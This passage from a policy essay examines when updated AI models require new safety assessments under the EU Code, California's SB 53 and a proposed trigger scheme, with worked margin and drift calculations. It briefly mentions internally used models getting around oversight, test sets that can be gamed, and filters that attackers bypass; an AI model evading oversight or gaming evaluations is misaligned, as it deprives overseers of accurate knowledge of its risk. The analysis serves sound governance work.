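1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new version to cause harm.
2. The new version scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may also disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
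3. There is no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

If so, the developer can skip the outside evaluation, and if this is true of every identified risk, it can skip the six-monthly report too.

The choice of reference matters because small differences can add up. Suppose each version scores one point higher than the last, and one point counts as negligible. If every version could serve as the reference for the next, the tenth successor would score ten points above the original without any version failing the comparison. The Code limits this by requiring a reference model to have completed a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code's publication. The Code describes the steps skipped by a version without an outside evaluation as parts of the full assessment. This suggests that such a version can't be the next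 reference, though the Code doesn't state so outright.

Separate guidelines from the Commission determine when a modified model legally becomes a new model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), changes by the original developer never create a new model, so version 960 would legally be the same model as version 940. Version 960 still isn't exempt from testing, because the duty to reassess lasts for the model's lifetime.

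A different company that modifies the model usually takes on no such duty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then it has to document only the modification. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the company could use almost 10²⁶ without becoming a provider. Few current modifications are expected to reach this threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Compute is a poor measure of risk because fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the original training compute.

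### What the American state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so many small rounds of training can together push a model over the threshold. The law's duties are now in effect, according to National Law Review.

The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". It doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to describe in its safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

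The trigger also requires developers to disclose information but does not directly require them to run tests. In its report, a large developer must summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its own framework and how far outside evaluators were involved. If the framework requires few tests for a modified version, the report can be short. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

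A developer that keeps citing version 940's test results for a very different version 960 might still violate the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest misjudgment about the size of a change would probably not violate it.

Similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers. These audits will happen whether or not the developer thinks a model has changed, but a model can go through many versions in a year.

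### Snapshots that only employees use

Developers often use a model internally for weeks or months before release. Under SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation. If the developer's engineers use version 900 as a coding agent, that use doesn't require a public report. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Its framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

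The European Code applies throughout development, but it requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market. Earlier snapshots need only quicker, often automated tests at points the developer has chosen and justified. These points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access. A sensible developer would include a test before employees give the model access to the company's servers, but the Code doesn't require this.

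### Fixed steps and safety margins

Testing at fixed intervals is an older idea from the companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a more efficient training method raises it.

Tests at intervals need a safety margin, because the model keeps improving between them. Anthropic aimed for a margin of about six times in effective compute. A model just below the warning level could then grow fourfold before its next test and still have 1/1.5, or about two thirds, of the compute at which it was expected to become dangerous. The same reasoning works for test scores:

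warning level = dangerous level − largest gain expected before the next test − measurement error.

Suppose a score of 0.60 is dangerous, the score rises by at most 0.02 a month, tests happen every six months and the measurement error is 0.03. The warning level is then 0.60 − 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.45. A model that scores 0.44 can continue until the next test.

The calculation fails if something other than gradual training raises the score. If the developer triples the model's reasoning budget and the score rises from 0.44 to 0.64, the model exceeds the dangerous level without any further training. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyberattack scores, mentioned earlier, show that this is a realistic worry.

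Fixed steps are still used, but increasingly to supplement judgment. The Code still requires a safety margin, which must allow for improvements after the test, tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. The margin should be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code gives no number.

Company frameworks have moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions in use in late 2025:

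- Anthropic's version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment if a model was notably more capable, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.
- OpenAI's version 2 had no fixed interval. It covered new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes in deployment that made earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. It also covered significant agents that only employees used.
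- Google DeepMind's version 3.0 extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, moved further toward a regular schedule and provides for risk reports every three to six months.

### Three triggers based on behavior

Abraham and Bucknall object that words such as "material change" are rarely tied to a measurable threshold. The objection is fair, though the European code does give examples. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own consequence.

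A capability trigger requires a full new evaluation if a change moves benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or introduces a new dangerous capability. This trigger is the closest to what people care about, but the developer has to run some tests to find out whether a full evaluation is required. Developers can also game known test sets, as Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge. A developer could keep the scores on those prompts steady while behavior elsewhere changes. Rotating the prompts or giving qualified outsiders secret ones would reduce this problem but not remove it.

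A drift trigger requires the developer to update its documentation. To check for drift, the developer sends a large set of fixed prompts to the old and new versions and measures how much the answers differ, for example by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. However, like KL divergence, it can react to a harmless change of style and miss a rare but dangerous change in behavior.

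A component trigger requires the developer to log and disclose, within a fixed period, changes to system prompts, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, reasoning budgets and tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens). It is the easiest of the three triggers to enforce, since the developer knows when it has edited a prompt. But it would produce a long list of trivial edits, and disclosure alone doesn't show which edits matter. The trigger also doesn't cover changes to the number format of the weights, so a provider that switched to 4-bit weights would have to disclose it only if another trigger applied.

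Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviors should count. Their proposal mainly suits models behind an API, because once anyone can download the weights, the original developer no longer controls most of the changes. They also recommend legal protection for good-faith benchmarking, since disclosure is of limited use if a provider's terms forbid outsiders from checking it.

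### Five changes under three sets of rules

The table applies the rules to five changes that a developer might make to version 940 after release.

| Change | European code | California's SB 53 | Abraham and Bucknall's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving the model in 4 bits | not named; new assessment if it materially undermines the old justification | developer decides whether the model is "substantially modified" | depends on capability and drift tests |
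| New system prompt | not named as a trigger, though the report must include the prompt; same general test | unclear whether a prompt modifies the model at all | disclosure, plus capability and drift tests |
| Another round of training | named as an example, if the effect is material | developer decides | depends on capability and drift tests |
| Moving a model name to a new snapshot | no rule on names; the new snapshot needs a valid assessment | no rule on names; report due if the snapshot is new or substantially modified | depends on capability and drift tests under the old name |
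| Larger reasoning budget | named as an example, if the effect is material | unclear, since the weights stay the same | disclosure, plus capability and drift tests |

None of the fifteen entries automatically requires a full new assessment. Company frameworks were no stricter. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, each of the five changes would have required a comprehensive assessment only if it made the model notably more capable or came after six months of accumulated improvements.

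The system prompt is the hardest case for laws written about models. The European code applies to models rather than systems, but it requires developers to consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. A new prompt that made the model much more likely to discuss weapons would change its tendencies, so it should count as a change under the code. California's wording is less helpful, because a developer could argue that the "frontier model" is the trained network, which a prompt doesn't change.

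Changes to who can use a model are also easy to miss. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations have concentrated on the standard public product. They less consistently cover trusted-access programs, in which vetted customers get a version with fewer safeguards. Admitting a thousand new customers to such a program can change the risk more than another round of training would, even though the weights stay the same.

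A developer also needs evidence to judge whether any of these changes is material. Under the European code, the quick tests during a model's life are supposed to provide it. Without them, a rule based on "reasonable grounds to believe" would give developers a reason not to test, since a developer that never tests the 4-bit copy has fewer grounds to believe anything has changed.

### The cost of strict triggers and the risk of loose ones

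Developers have good reasons to resist a rule that requires a full assessment after every change. The European code suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most risks and test methods. In that time, about four weeks, a company with Cursor's five-hour release cycle could ship around 130 updates. Frequent testing also uses up fresh test prompts. And if every release requires an expensive assessment, a developer may save up changes and release them together, which makes it harder to discover which one caused a problem.

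The most serious objection is that retesting can delay safety fixes. If attackers find a way past the filters on version 940, a four-week wait leaves the model vulnerable during that time. The European code partly avoids this, because a fix that only reduces risk doesn't undermine the justification for releasing the model. But a developer can't always know in advance that a fix has no harmful side effects.

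The case against loose triggers is that many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose version 940 gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of some class of requests, and each of twelve updates raises that rate by a tenth. No single update looks material, but after the twelfth the rate is

0.1% × 1.1¹² ≈ 0.31%,

more than three times the original. A developer that compares each version only with the one before it will almost certainly miss this. With the formula used earlier for refusal rates, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% takes about 1.6 million answers from each version, while detecting the whole rise from 0.1% to 0.31% takes about 7,100.

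The developer should therefore compare every new version with the last one that was fully assessed, not just with its immediate predecessor. This takes little extra work, since the assessed version's answers are already on file, and it stops a developer from dividing one large change into several that each stay below a threshold. The European code supports this approach, because its main test is whether the justification in the report still holds, however many updates contributed to the change. But it doesn't explicitly require the developer to measure the total change since the last full assessment.

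Comparing against a fixed reference would also make it safer to release urgent fixes before testing is complete. The developer could release a fix at once, run quick tests the same day and complete the remaining tests by a set deadline. If the quick tests showed a new problem, it could restore the last fully assessed version, much as OpenAI returned to an earlier GPT-4o. It would also have to restore the old system prompt and filters, because nobody would have tested the old weights with the new safeguards.
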